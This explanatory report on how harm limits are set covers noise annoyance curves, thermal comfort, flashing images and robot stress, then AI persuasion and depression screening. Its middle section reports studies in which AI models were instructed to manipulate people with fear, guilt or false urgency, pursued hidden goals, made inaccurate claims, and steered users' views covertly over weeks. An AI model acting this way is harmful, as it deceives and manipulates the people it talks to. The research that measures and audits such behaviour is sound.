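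The convention for counting people as highly annoyed goes back to a 1978 paper by T. J. Schultz, who wanted to include only people for whom noise was a serious issue, according to Gjestland (2024), in *Measuring Community Response to Noise*. It counts people who choose 8, 9 or 10 on the numerical scale, or who answer "very" or "extremely" on the verbal scale. Those two answers cover a larger share of their scale, so ISO suggests counting each "very" as 0.4 of a person when comparing the two. If 15 of 200 residents answer "very" and 5 answer "extremely", 10 per cent are highly annoyed by the simple count and 5.5 per cent by the weighted one.

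WHO Europe's expert group got from such percentages to a decibel value as follows:

1. **Match answers to noise.** Researchers estimate the noise at each respondent's address, usually from traffic data. The measure is a yearly average outside the loudest wall of the building, called L<sub>den</sub>. It treats evening noise as 5 decibels louder than it is and night noise as 10 decibels louder, because people are more sensitive then.
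2. **Draw the curve.** *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*, a 2017 review by Rainer Guski and two colleagues, combined 25 road traffic surveys with 34,112 respondents. With L for the noise level, the fitted curve is: percentage highly annoyed = 78.9270 − 3.1162·L + 0.0342·L².
3. **Choose an acceptable share.** The group chose 10 per cent.
4. **Read off the level.** At 53.3 decibels, the formula gives 78.9 − 166.1 + 97.2 = 10.0.
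5. **Compare with other effects.** The group took the lowest level that any of the main health effects required, and rounded it to 53. Noise laws often use steps of 5 decibels, which would have meant 50, but the group feared that such uneven rounding would look arbitrary.

WHO's constitution defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, so the group could treat annoyance as a health effect. It first considered accepting that 5 per cent of people would have highly disturbed sleep, decided that this was too many, and chose 3 per cent. It kept 10 per cent for high annoyance because the effect is milder. On a scale from 0 (no disability) to 1 (the most severe), high annoyance has a weight of 0.02 and highly disturbed sleep 0.07. Choosing these percentages is the same kind of judgement as choosing the 75th percentile for robots, except that the group published its reasons.

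Annoyance also determined the limit for road traffic noise. The group's criterion for heart disease, a 5 per cent rise in risk, corresponds to 59.3 decibels, so the limit would have been about 59 decibels if the experts had not counted annoyance as harm.

### How firm the number is

The curve is very flat near 53 decibels, where each extra decibel adds only about half a percentage point. A small change in the acceptable share therefore changes the limit a lot. An acceptable share of 15 per cent would have given a limit of 60 decibels, and 5 per cent would have given no limit, because the curve never falls below 7.9 per cent.

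Below about 46 decibels, the predicted annoyance rises as noise falls, reaching 9 per cent at 40 decibels. Hegewald, Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *The Burden of Disease Due to Road Traffic Noise in Hesse, Germany*, objected that annoyance ought to start low and rise steadily with noise. The prediction rises at low noise levels because the only surveys with data at 40 decibels were five Alpine studies in Austria, where valley slopes reflect sound and residents had argued for years about lorry traffic. Three of these studies also used a looser definition of "highly annoyed".

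Local differences are enormous. At 65 decibels, the estimated share of highly annoyed people was 56 per cent along main roads in Austria's Inn valley and under 1 per cent in Thai Nguyen, Vietnam. One survey in Hong Kong supplied nearly 30 per cent of all respondents and largely determined the course of the curve. Guski and his colleagues therefore fitted a second curve without the Alpine and Asian surveys, and it looks quite different:

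| Evidence on road traffic noise | Level at which 10% are highly annoyed (dB) |
|---|---|
| German survey, 2018–19 | 35 |
| WHO curve, 25 surveys | 53 |
| Same review, without Alpine and Asian surveys | 59 |
| Older European reference curve | 62 |

The German figure, from Benz, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2025), *Noise Annoyance and Sleep Disturbance Due to Road Traffic and Railway Noise*, deserves the least weight. They used the looser verbal definition without the correction, and only 7 per cent of the people they contacted took part. Their noise maps covered only major roads, so someone with 35 decibels on the map may live on a busy side street. The article also puts the share at 16 per cent at 40 decibels, which doesn't fit with 10 per cent at 35 decibels on such a flat curve.

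The other three values span 9 decibels, an eightfold difference in sound energy, like that between one car and eight. Some evidence favours the WHO figure. *Representative Exposure–Annoyance Relationships Due to Transportation Noises in Japan* found almost the same annoyance as the WHO data at around 54 decibels, but considerably more above that, reaching 43 per cent at 70 decibels against the WHO's 28 per cent. *Evidence Relating to Environmental Noise Exposure and Annoyance, Sleep Disturbance*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2019, expected new data to make no large difference for roads.

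WHO Europe graded the evidence for the curve itself as low quality. It reached a rating of "moderate", the minimum for a strong recommendation, partly through a separate analysis that found the odds of high annoyance nearly tripled between 50 and 60 decibels. That analysis is good evidence that louder roads annoy more people, but it doesn't show where the curve passes 10 per cent, which is what the limit depends on.

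Measured annoyance depends partly on the questionnaire. In 43 surveys that asked both of ISO's questions, the same people appeared more annoyed on the verbal scale than on the numerical one, a difference equivalent to as much as 6 decibels of noise. Gjestland also estimates that people who fill in a form report more annoyance than people who talk to an interviewer, equivalent to at least another 5 decibels. A large survey of 20 US airports seemed to show that Americans had become less tolerant of aircraft noise, by 13 decibels compared with the older reference curve. After Gjestland corrected for the scale, the postal questionnaire and the amount of air traffic, the gap was under 3 decibels. *The Effect of an Alternative Definition of “Percent Highly Annoyed”* points out that the WHO review combined surveys with stricter and looser cut-offs for “highly annoyed” without converting them, although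 only 3 of the 26 road surveys it considered used the looser one. Pain researchers had a similar problem when different instructions to volunteers produced different thresholds.

EU law uses the curves but not the 53-decibel limit. The European Commission's *Commission Directive (EU) 2020/367* (2020) has governments calculate how many residents are highly annoyed by traffic, and accepts other curves from high-quality studies. Even where nobody enforces the limit, an authority can use the curves to estimate what a quieter road surface or a lower speed limit would achieve. Hegewald and colleagues calculated that cutting road noise by 3 decibels throughout Hesse would prevent 23 per cent of the ill health it causes there, counting annoyance, lost sleep, depression and heart disease.

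### The dispute over airports

WHO Europe recommends limiting aircraft noise to 45 decibels, based on 12 surveys. *A Systematic Review of the Basis for WHO's New Recommendation* (Gjestland, 2018) used 18 surveys, including six of those 12, and arrived at 53 decibels. An airport could have about six times as many identical flights under the higher limit.

He objected mainly to the choice of surveys. Six of the 12 came from a study of high blood pressure that included only people aged 45 to 70 and asked about daytime and night-time aircraft noise separately. By his count, eight of the airports had recently undergone abrupt changes, such as a new runway, or had faced public argument about expansion. People living near such airports are typically as annoyed as people near other airports where the noise is 6 to 9 decibels louder.

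Guski, Schreckenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Gjestland, T. A Systematic Review*, replied that they had included every survey that met their criteria, and that newer research finds little effect of age. They also rejected Gjestland's method, which assumes that annoyance rises with noise at the same rate everywhere. Under that assumption, the percentage of people highly annoyed is 100·exp(−10^(−0.03(L − C + 4.7))), where L is the noise level and C is the level at which about half a community is highly annoyed. Communities then differ only in C, which shifts the curve along the noise axis without changing its shape. The 62 decibels in the table above come from this formula, with Gjestland's C of 78.3 for the older road curve. When Guski and colleagues plotted the 12 airport surveys separately, the curves all had different shapes. Gjestland answered a day later in *Reply to Guski,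 Schreckenberg, Schuemer, Brink and Stansfeld*, and still called their assumptions controversial.

Guski and colleagues were probably right about the shape of the curves, but their argument somewhat weakens their own limit. They wrote that it is "very doubtful" whether a common curve can be derived from such different surveys. If so, both 45 and 53 decibels are averages over airports that have little in common.

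Noise level is also a weak predictor of any one person's annoyance. Across 15 aircraft surveys, it accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in people's annoyance. Attitudes to the airport and sensitivity to noise matter too, but much of the variation remains unexplained. A limit can still work, because setting one only requires predicting how many people in a neighbourhood will be highly annoyed, not which ones.

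### Heat and cold

ISO 7730, the standard on thermal comfort, also starts from what people report. The Danish engineer Ole Fanger put volunteers in climate chambers and had them rate how they felt on a seven-point scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). From such ratings he built an equation that predicts the average vote from the air temperature, the heat radiated by surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. A second equation turns the predicted average vote, V, into the percentage of people who will be dissatisfied because they feel clearly too warm or too cool:

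percentage dissatisfied = 100 − 95·exp(−0.03353·V⁴ − 0.2179·V²)

The formula gives a predicted 5 per cent of people dissatisfied even at a neutral vote of 0, since no temperature suits everyone. The figure rises to 10 per cent at half a point towards warm or cool.

The standard offers three categories, with fewer than 6, 10 or 15 per cent of people dissatisfied, and whoever commissions the building chooses between them. For the middle category, an office where people sit in light summer clothes should be between 23 and 26 degrees. An engineer can design a ventilation system to meet that range and check the result with a thermometer. The three categories make it clearer that the acceptable share is a choice than the single percentile behind the robot table does.

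### Flashing images

Flashing images can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. These seizures are a physical injury, but they belong here because the cause is what a screen shows. In December 1997, an episode of *Pokémon* with rapid red and blue flashes sent nearly 700 viewers in Japan to hospital.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for making websites usable by disabled people, allow no more than three flashes in any second. Flashes that are small or faint enough are exempt. The guidelines define a flash by how much the brightness changes, so software can check every frame of a video for violations before anyone watches it.

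The rule limits light regardless of what the pictures mean, so a frightening film passes if it doesn't flash. Content can therefore have a harm limit, at least when the harm comes from a physical property that a machine can measure.

### Stress beside a robot

Noise, heat and flashes are all physical doses, and people react to them soon enough to connect the effect with its cause. WHO Europe's expert group relied on this when it accepted one-off surveys as evidence on annoyance and disturbed sleep. Such surveys are normally weak evidence about causes because they cannot show what came first, but the group considered both to be immediate effects of noise.

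By the same reasoning, stress beside a robot looks like a good candidate for a limit. An arm's speed and distance are easy to measure, and a person who flinches does so immediately. In 2010, Tamio Arai and colleagues in Japan tried to find such limits by having people do assembly work near a moving robot arm, recording electrical changes in the skin that accompany sweating, and asking about the strain afterwards. They proposed that the robot should stay at least two metres away and move no faster than 0.5 metres per second.

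The speed is practical, since it is close to the 0.58 metres per second that ISO's formula allows a typical robot near a worker's chest. But the distance is impractical because a robot that has to stay two metres away cannot hand anyone a part. If a committee adopted both numbers, it would rule out most of the work for which factories removed the fences around robots.

The skin signal is also hard to interpret. It rises with surprise, effort and excitement as well as with fear, so a strong response doesn't show that a person is suffering. Questionnaires are more direct. Godspeed, a widely used set that Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, includes a short scale for perceived safety on which people place themselves between pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed". But robot researchers don't seem to have agreed on a score that counts as highly stressed, or to have anything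 like the 25 surveys behind the road traffic curve. Most people also get used to a machine, so a first encounter in a laboratory may overstate the stress a worker feels after a month beside it.

So a limit needs more than a physical dose and a quick effect. Noise researchers also had decades of surveys with similar questions, and a body with the authority to decide that 10 per cent was acceptable. With work and agreement, robot stress could have both too.

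### Psychological stress in machinery law

The EU's Machinery Directive already requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible. The new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, keeps that duty from January 2027. It also requires that where people share a space with a machine or interact with it, manufacturers prevent both dangerous contact and psychological stress from the interaction.

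The Regulation gives no number for contact or stress. Installers can use ISO's table for contact, but there is no such table for stress, even in the care robot standard that lists it as a hazard. ISO 10075, a series on mental workload, defines terms and gives principles for designing work but sets no maximum. A manufacturer who wants to show that a robot is not too stressful has to choose the measure, the people to test and the acceptable result.

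## Measuring persuasion and manipulation by AI systems

Researchers have an agreed measure of persuasion by a chatbot, but not of stress from working beside a robot. Since late 2024, tens of thousands of people have rated an opinion on a scale, talked for a few minutes with an AI model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the opinion again. These studies have had far more volunteers than the Mainz group had for its work on pain, but it is much less clear what harm a limit on persuasion should prevent.

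### The effect to prevent

A doctor who convinces a patient to have a vaccination has changed a mind, and so has a salesman who invents a deadline. El-Sayed and other researchers, mostly at Google, separate such cases by the means used. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for all influence that a person can in theory resist, which excludes coercion by threats. They divide it in two:

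- Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
- Manipulation works by exploiting people's biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make their decisions worse. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case.

They concede that this distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite good research on exercise and shame a client about his body in the same session.

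The process of manipulation harms a person even if they resist it, because it fails to respect their ability to think for themselves. The outcome can also be harmful, for instance if they hand over their savings. Honest persuasion can have a harmful outcome too, as in El-Sayed's example of someone who follows sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

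A limit could therefore target the process, the outcome or the change of opinion. The change of opinion is the easiest to measure, but good arguments cause it too.

Changes in opinion are also a poor guide to changes in behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to nearly 15,000 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of their two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition,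 while the added signatures came mainly from people who already did. A limit on opinion change could therefore still allow a model to push people into acting on opinions they already hold.

### How a persuasion experiment works

The largest experiments, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, went like this:

1. A British adult rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100.
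2. A computer assigned them at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. In the treatment group, they exchanged between two and ten messages with an AI model that argued for one side. The control group had no persuasive conversation.
4. Everyone rated the statement again.
5. The researchers subtracted the control group's average from the treatment group's.

If the treatment group ends at 58 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike in everything but the conversation, so if the groups are big enough, a difference this large must come from the conversation. The control group also shows how much ratings would have changed anyway, since people rarely give the same rating twice.

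Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers collected 76,977 responses on 707 issues, using 19 models. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and persuaded people 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message of 200 words. They also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
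| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies each time (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The training a company does after finishing the basic model mattered even more. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size.

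These gains came with lower accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers instructed the March version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of settings, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

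Hause Lin and colleagues studied chatbot persuasion during real elections in a *Nature* paper published in December 2025. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chats of about six minutes moved about 2,300 US voters two to four points towards the candidate they liked less. Scientific American reports that the effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, and that bots that gave no evidence were less persuasive. Participants knew the bot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether a real campaign would have the same effect, according to the publisher's press release on Nature Asia.

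### Looking for a dose

The best candidate for a dose so far is the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence. It compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the later rounds, moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed by 4.1 points.

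The researchers also limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in average effect.

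Limits on the length and delay of replies are the nearest thing to a robot's speed limit. A developer can set both, an inspector can check them with a word counter and a stopwatch, and changing them changes the AI's effect on people. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The limits would also slow down every useful answer, including those that aren't meant to persuade, such as recipes.

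The link between claims and persuasion is also less regular than the link between force and pain. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. They told some of the models to use information, the same instruction that had worked best in 2025. It helped several models a little, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. It was also the weakest of eight strategies at getting people to sign petitions. A cap on claims might therefore do little to limit a model that appeals to people's feelings of commitment or guilt.

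Another advantage of pain thresholds is that they depend on people, not machines. If a certain pressure hurts someone's palm, it will hurt whichever robot applies it, so one study of volunteers can serve every manufacturer for years. In persuasion experiments, researchers measure the effect of a particular model on particular people. Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2025 and had to run another in November because companies had released new models. Without a dose that has the same effect whichever model delivers it, researchers need new volunteers to test each release.

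### Counting manipulation and measuring its success

Most of these experiments measure persuasion in general. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) set out to measure manipulation specifically. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

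Participants first gave an opinion from 0 to 100, for example on a policy, on how to split an investment between a safe and a risky fund, or on which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements. Chance then put each person in one of three groups:

- The first group read cards with one-sided arguments and never met the AI.
- The second group talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions not to deceive.
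- The third group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking part of a small bonus. The published counts give the share of people who crossed to the side being argued, among those who had started on the other side:

| Subject | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and orders to manipulate |
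|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, both versions of the model beat the cards, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. In health, only the version told to manipulate beat the cards. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training may have made it stiff on medical subjects. The cards may also have been more convincing there because they looked like reviews from other users.

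The researchers distinguish a model's propensity to manipulate (how often it tries) from its efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour). To measure propensity, they had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model with orders to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the model without them. Despite this difference, the model with orders to manipulate changed hardly any more people's minds.

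The type of cue seems to matter. People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. A model might well appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

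Results in India also differed significantly from those in the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while US and UK results were often similar. Noise researchers ran into the same kind of difference between countries when they tried to draw one annoyance curve for Austria and Vietnam.

The AI judge agreed with expert labels 94.8 per cent of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time on a set of difficult cases. The difficult set is deliberately unrepresentative, so the judge's accuracy on real conversations probably lies between these figures. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement with experts was 0.15 for the AI judge and slightly below zero for ordinary raters. By comparison, the Mainz group's average force thresholds hardly changed when it switched examiners.

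Factual claims are much easier to count than manipulative cues. In the 2025 experiments, the software's counts of claims had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Anyone who wants to set a limit faces an awkward choice between claims, which are not harmful in themselves, and manipulative cues, which are closer to the harm but hard to count.

### Ordinary use and the passage of time

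In these experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a subject with a chatbot for several minutes, which most users never do. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began to argue covertly against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when a conversation gave it a natural opening.

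Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions differ. A single open conversation at the end, with users from another group, moved opinions by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, the campaign would have gained about 1 percentage point and the conversation 21.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw an argument about it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity doesn't explain everything. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.8 in the lowest third, and were no more persuaded, though this is a small range of exposure. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words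 on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The laboratory results can still be right. Mainz researchers pressed every volunteer's hand dozens of times, while a factory worker may go months without being touched by a robot. That difference doesn't make the pain thresholds too low. Laboratory studies measure what happens when contact occurs, and field studies also reflect how often it occurs. A limit can be based on the effect of contact alone, but an estimate of total harm also needs its frequency.

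How long an effect lasts also matters, because lasting changes in opinion are the ones that count. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months after their contest between AI and experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A committee that wanted to limit lasting changes would have to wait months for its measurements, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

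### What a four-point shift means

A conversation that raises average agreement by 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100 could affect individuals in very different ways. In a group of 100 people, each person might move by 4 points, say from 40 to 44. Or 96 people might not move at all while 4 go from 0 to 100, which also gives an average of 4 points.

| | Group A: everyone moves a little | Group B: four people reverse |
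|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 4 | 4 |
| 75th percentile of shifts | 4 | 0 |
| 95th percentile of shifts | 4 | 0 |
| Largest shift | 4 | 100 |
| People who change sides | None, if all start at 40 | 4 in 100 |

If a limit used the 75th percentile, as the robot table does, and capped it at a shift of 3 points, group A would fail and group B would pass. Yet most people would probably worry more about a chatbot that completely reverses four people's views. The 95th percentile gives the same result. A limit on the share of people who change sides, such as 2 per cent, would fail group B and pass group A. A percentile doesn't show how far the people above it shifted, and in persuasion the few who are very easily moved may be the ones who most need protecting.

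Counting people who change sides also has a problem, because the result depends on where the dividing line is. In the DeepMind study, a move from 49 to 51 counts as changing sides, but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

A deeper difference is that the Mainz pain studies measured each volunteer's threshold directly. In a persuasion experiment, each person either talks to the chatbot or doesn't, so nobody knows what that person would have answered otherwise. Researchers can compare the spread of answers in the two groups, which would reveal a case as extreme as group B, but they can't tell which individuals the chatbot persuaded. The percentiles in the table are also percentiles of the response, whereas the robot limits are percentiles of the dose at which people respond. The equivalent dose would be the number of claims it takes to persuade each person.

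A committee might prefer to set the limit at a level of persuasion that society already accepts, such as that of a campaign advertisement. Chen and colleagues found that a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and all four models in that experiment had a larger effect than the video, so all four would exceed a limit set at the video's effect. On the minimum wage, a comparable advertisement had an estimated effect of only 5.9 points, so the limit would change with the issue.

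A limit on the size of the shift also gives an odd result in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues. With a ceiling of 5 percentage points, the open conversation, in which people could tell that the chatbot was arguing with them, would fail, and the secret campaign, which most people would call manipulation, would pass.

Most of these studies recruited adults who choose to take online surveys, much as the Mainz study recruited healthy adults of working age. The DeepMind study leaves vulnerable people, and conversations about mental health and romance, for later work. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive settings moved participants by an estimated 15.9 points overall, but by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. The choice of reference group could therefore matter about as much for persuasion as it does for the breastbone.

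### Whether anything corresponds to pain

People can report pain at once, hardly anyone wants it, it normally comes before injury, and the person the robot touches feels it. A change of opinion does not reliably have any of these features.

Someone who is being manipulated usually doesn't know it and so can't report it, and if they notice, the manipulation may stop working. In the contest with experts, people's feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Targets of the covert campaign on basic income did rate the chatbot as more biased and more eager to persuade, but only by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

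The nearest equivalent to the Mainz volunteer's button is a study in which people repeatedly report their belief while they talk. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes dialogues of this kind lasting up to ten minutes. This method could show when a view starts to change, and perhaps after how many claims, but not whether the argument that changed it was fair. Repeatedly asking people what they believe may also make them more careful than usual.

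Even when people are warned, the share who are persuaded doesn't show whether they were manipulated. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote certain products and labelled those products "Sponsored", yet 55.5 per cent chose one. They may have been manipulated, or they may have liked the product and not minded the label.

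**Good and bad shifts.** Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, more than the 0.36 from the open conversation about basic income. A limit on the size of belief shifts that was low enough to rule out the basic income conversation would also rule out these corrections of false beliefs. Pressure limits in factories don't have this problem, because a factory has no use for a robot pressing on a worker's hand, although pressure from a care robot can be beneficial.

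A limit could apply only to shifts toward bad opinions, but then somebody has to decide which opinions are bad. Evidence can show that a belief about vaccines is false, but it can't show which opinion about basic income is bad. If a government decided that, it would have the influence over opinion that the limit was meant to prevent.

The DeepMind researchers used invented funds and small bonuses because it would be unethical to cause real harm in an experiment. There is at least some evidence that a robot pressing on someone without causing pain won't injure them. But nobody has shown that a model that fails to get people to stake a pound on an invented fund would also fail to talk someone out of their savings. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the study, acknowledges that the behaviour seen there does not necessarily predict behaviour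 in the real world.

**Harm to society.** Suppose a candidate leads by 51 per cent to 49, and a chatbot company secretly moves one voter in a hundred to the other side, making the election a tie. The voters who switched may be no worse off, and the others never talked to the chatbot about politics. Experiments on individuals would find no injury, because the harm is to the fairness of the election. Robots don't cause this kind of harm. The injuries they cause add up across workers, so twice as many workers with sore hands is twice the harm. A one-point shift in votes, however, can change the result of one election and have no effect on the result of another.

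The researchers disagree somewhat about how worried to be. Velez and colleagues think a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and would put customers off, but they accept that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues, after the contest with experts, warn that influence could shift to whoever controls the strongest models. Both could be right, since a campaign that openly sends chatbots to talk to voters doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

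### Counting the methods instead

A good reply to most of these objections is that an inspector can identify a manipulative method without showing that it caused harm. A false deadline is deceptive whether or not the customer buys. Under El-Sayed's definitions the attempt is itself a wrong, so a limit could apply to the model's replies without anyone having to measure a change of opinion or decide which opinions are good. A developer could also test the replies before release, without volunteers.

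The DeepMind study gives some idea of how this would work. Besides conversations with real people, it included artificial ones in which a second AI model played the participant. The judge found manipulative cues in 64.5 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, 22.3 per cent when it was only given a hidden goal, and 1.9 per cent when it was told to help the participant decide. Only the model told to help would meet a limit of 5 per cent of replies.

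Such a limit needs a list of methods, each with a definition that different people apply in the same way. DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear covers exaggerating real dangers and inventing new ones, so a judge has to know how dangerous the thing really is. For example, "this could kill you" is a fair warning about smoking but an exaggeration about a cup of coffee. DeepMind's eight cues also leave out plain false statements, the most obvious deceptive method, which fact-checkers can count more reliably and which cause a different kind of harm.

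The test would also have to account for instructions that the inspector never sees, because a model that passes with its standard settings may behave differently once a company adds a hidden goal. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. This should work against a company that steers all its users in one direction, but less well against one that steers only certain users, unless the auditors can pose as those users.

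The main weakness of a limit on manipulative cues is that the number of cues has not been linked to harmful outcomes. In the policy conversations, cutting the share of manipulative replies from 30 to 9 per cent would have prevented almost no changes of mind. So such a limit can't be justified as preventing harmful outcomes in the way that a lower force prevents pain. It would protect people from being manipulated, much as the rules against misleading advertising protect them from being misled, and EU law already bans some manipulative AI techniques if they are likely to cause significant harm. For that purpose, the AI judge may be good enough to catch a model that lies about deadlines in every other reply, but near the limit, where a developer has most reason to dispute the measurement, experts and the judge barely agree on what counts as a manipulative cue.

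## Measuring psychological harm from chatbots and companions

Psychological harm is easier to define than manipulation. Doctors have measured depression and anxiety for decades, mostly with short questionnaires. Many of these have a cut-off, a score at which a person probably has the illness. A committee setting a harm limit for chatbots could use such a cut-off as its target effect, but it would still have to find out what about a chatbot causes the effect and how much of it is too much.

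### Questionnaires with a cut-off

The PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire, asks how often each of nine symptoms has bothered a person over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* gives the usual severity bands, which are mild from 5 points, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20. A score of 10 is also the usual cut-off for probable major depression.

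This cut-off does the same job as the 8 out of 10 that makes a resident "highly annoyed" by noise. The difference is that researchers can check it against a clinical interview:

1. A group of people fill in the questionnaire.
2. An interviewer questions each of them about their symptoms and decides who has major depression.
3. For every possible cut-off, the researchers work out the sensitivity, which is the share of depressed people who score at or above it, and the specificity, which is the share of everyone else who score below it.
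4. They pick a cut-off, often the one with the highest sum of the two.

*The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression* did this with patients in Botswana:

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| 9 | 72.4% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 79.6% |
| 11 | 60.0% | 81.6% |

A higher cut-off misses more depressed people but wrongly flags fewer healthy ones. In Botswana, a cut-off of 9 beat 10 by half a percentage point, a gap that a few different answers could have reversed. Results vary much more between small studies. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* examined 100 of them, half with fewer than about 28 depressed people, and found "best" cut-offs from 3 to 18. *The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2* warns that studies tend to publish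 only the results around their own best cut-off, so combining those results makes the questionnaire look more accurate than it is.

The remedy is to pool the answers of all 44,503 participants. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* reports that, at a cut-off of 10, sensitivity and specificity are then both 85 per cent when the questionnaire is compared with interviews in which the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Sensitivity falls to between 67 and 75 per cent when the comparison is with fully scripted interviews, so the questionnaire's accuracy depends partly on what the researchers compare it with.

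Even 85 per cent leaves many errors. In the pooled data, about one person in ten was depressed. At that rate, the PHQ-9 would flag 85 of the 100 depressed people in a group of 1,000 and 135 of the 900 others, so most of the people it flags are not depressed. These errors also make a chatbot's effect harder to detect in a trial. If a chatbot raised the number of depressed people from 100 to 120, the number flagged would rise only from 220 to 234.

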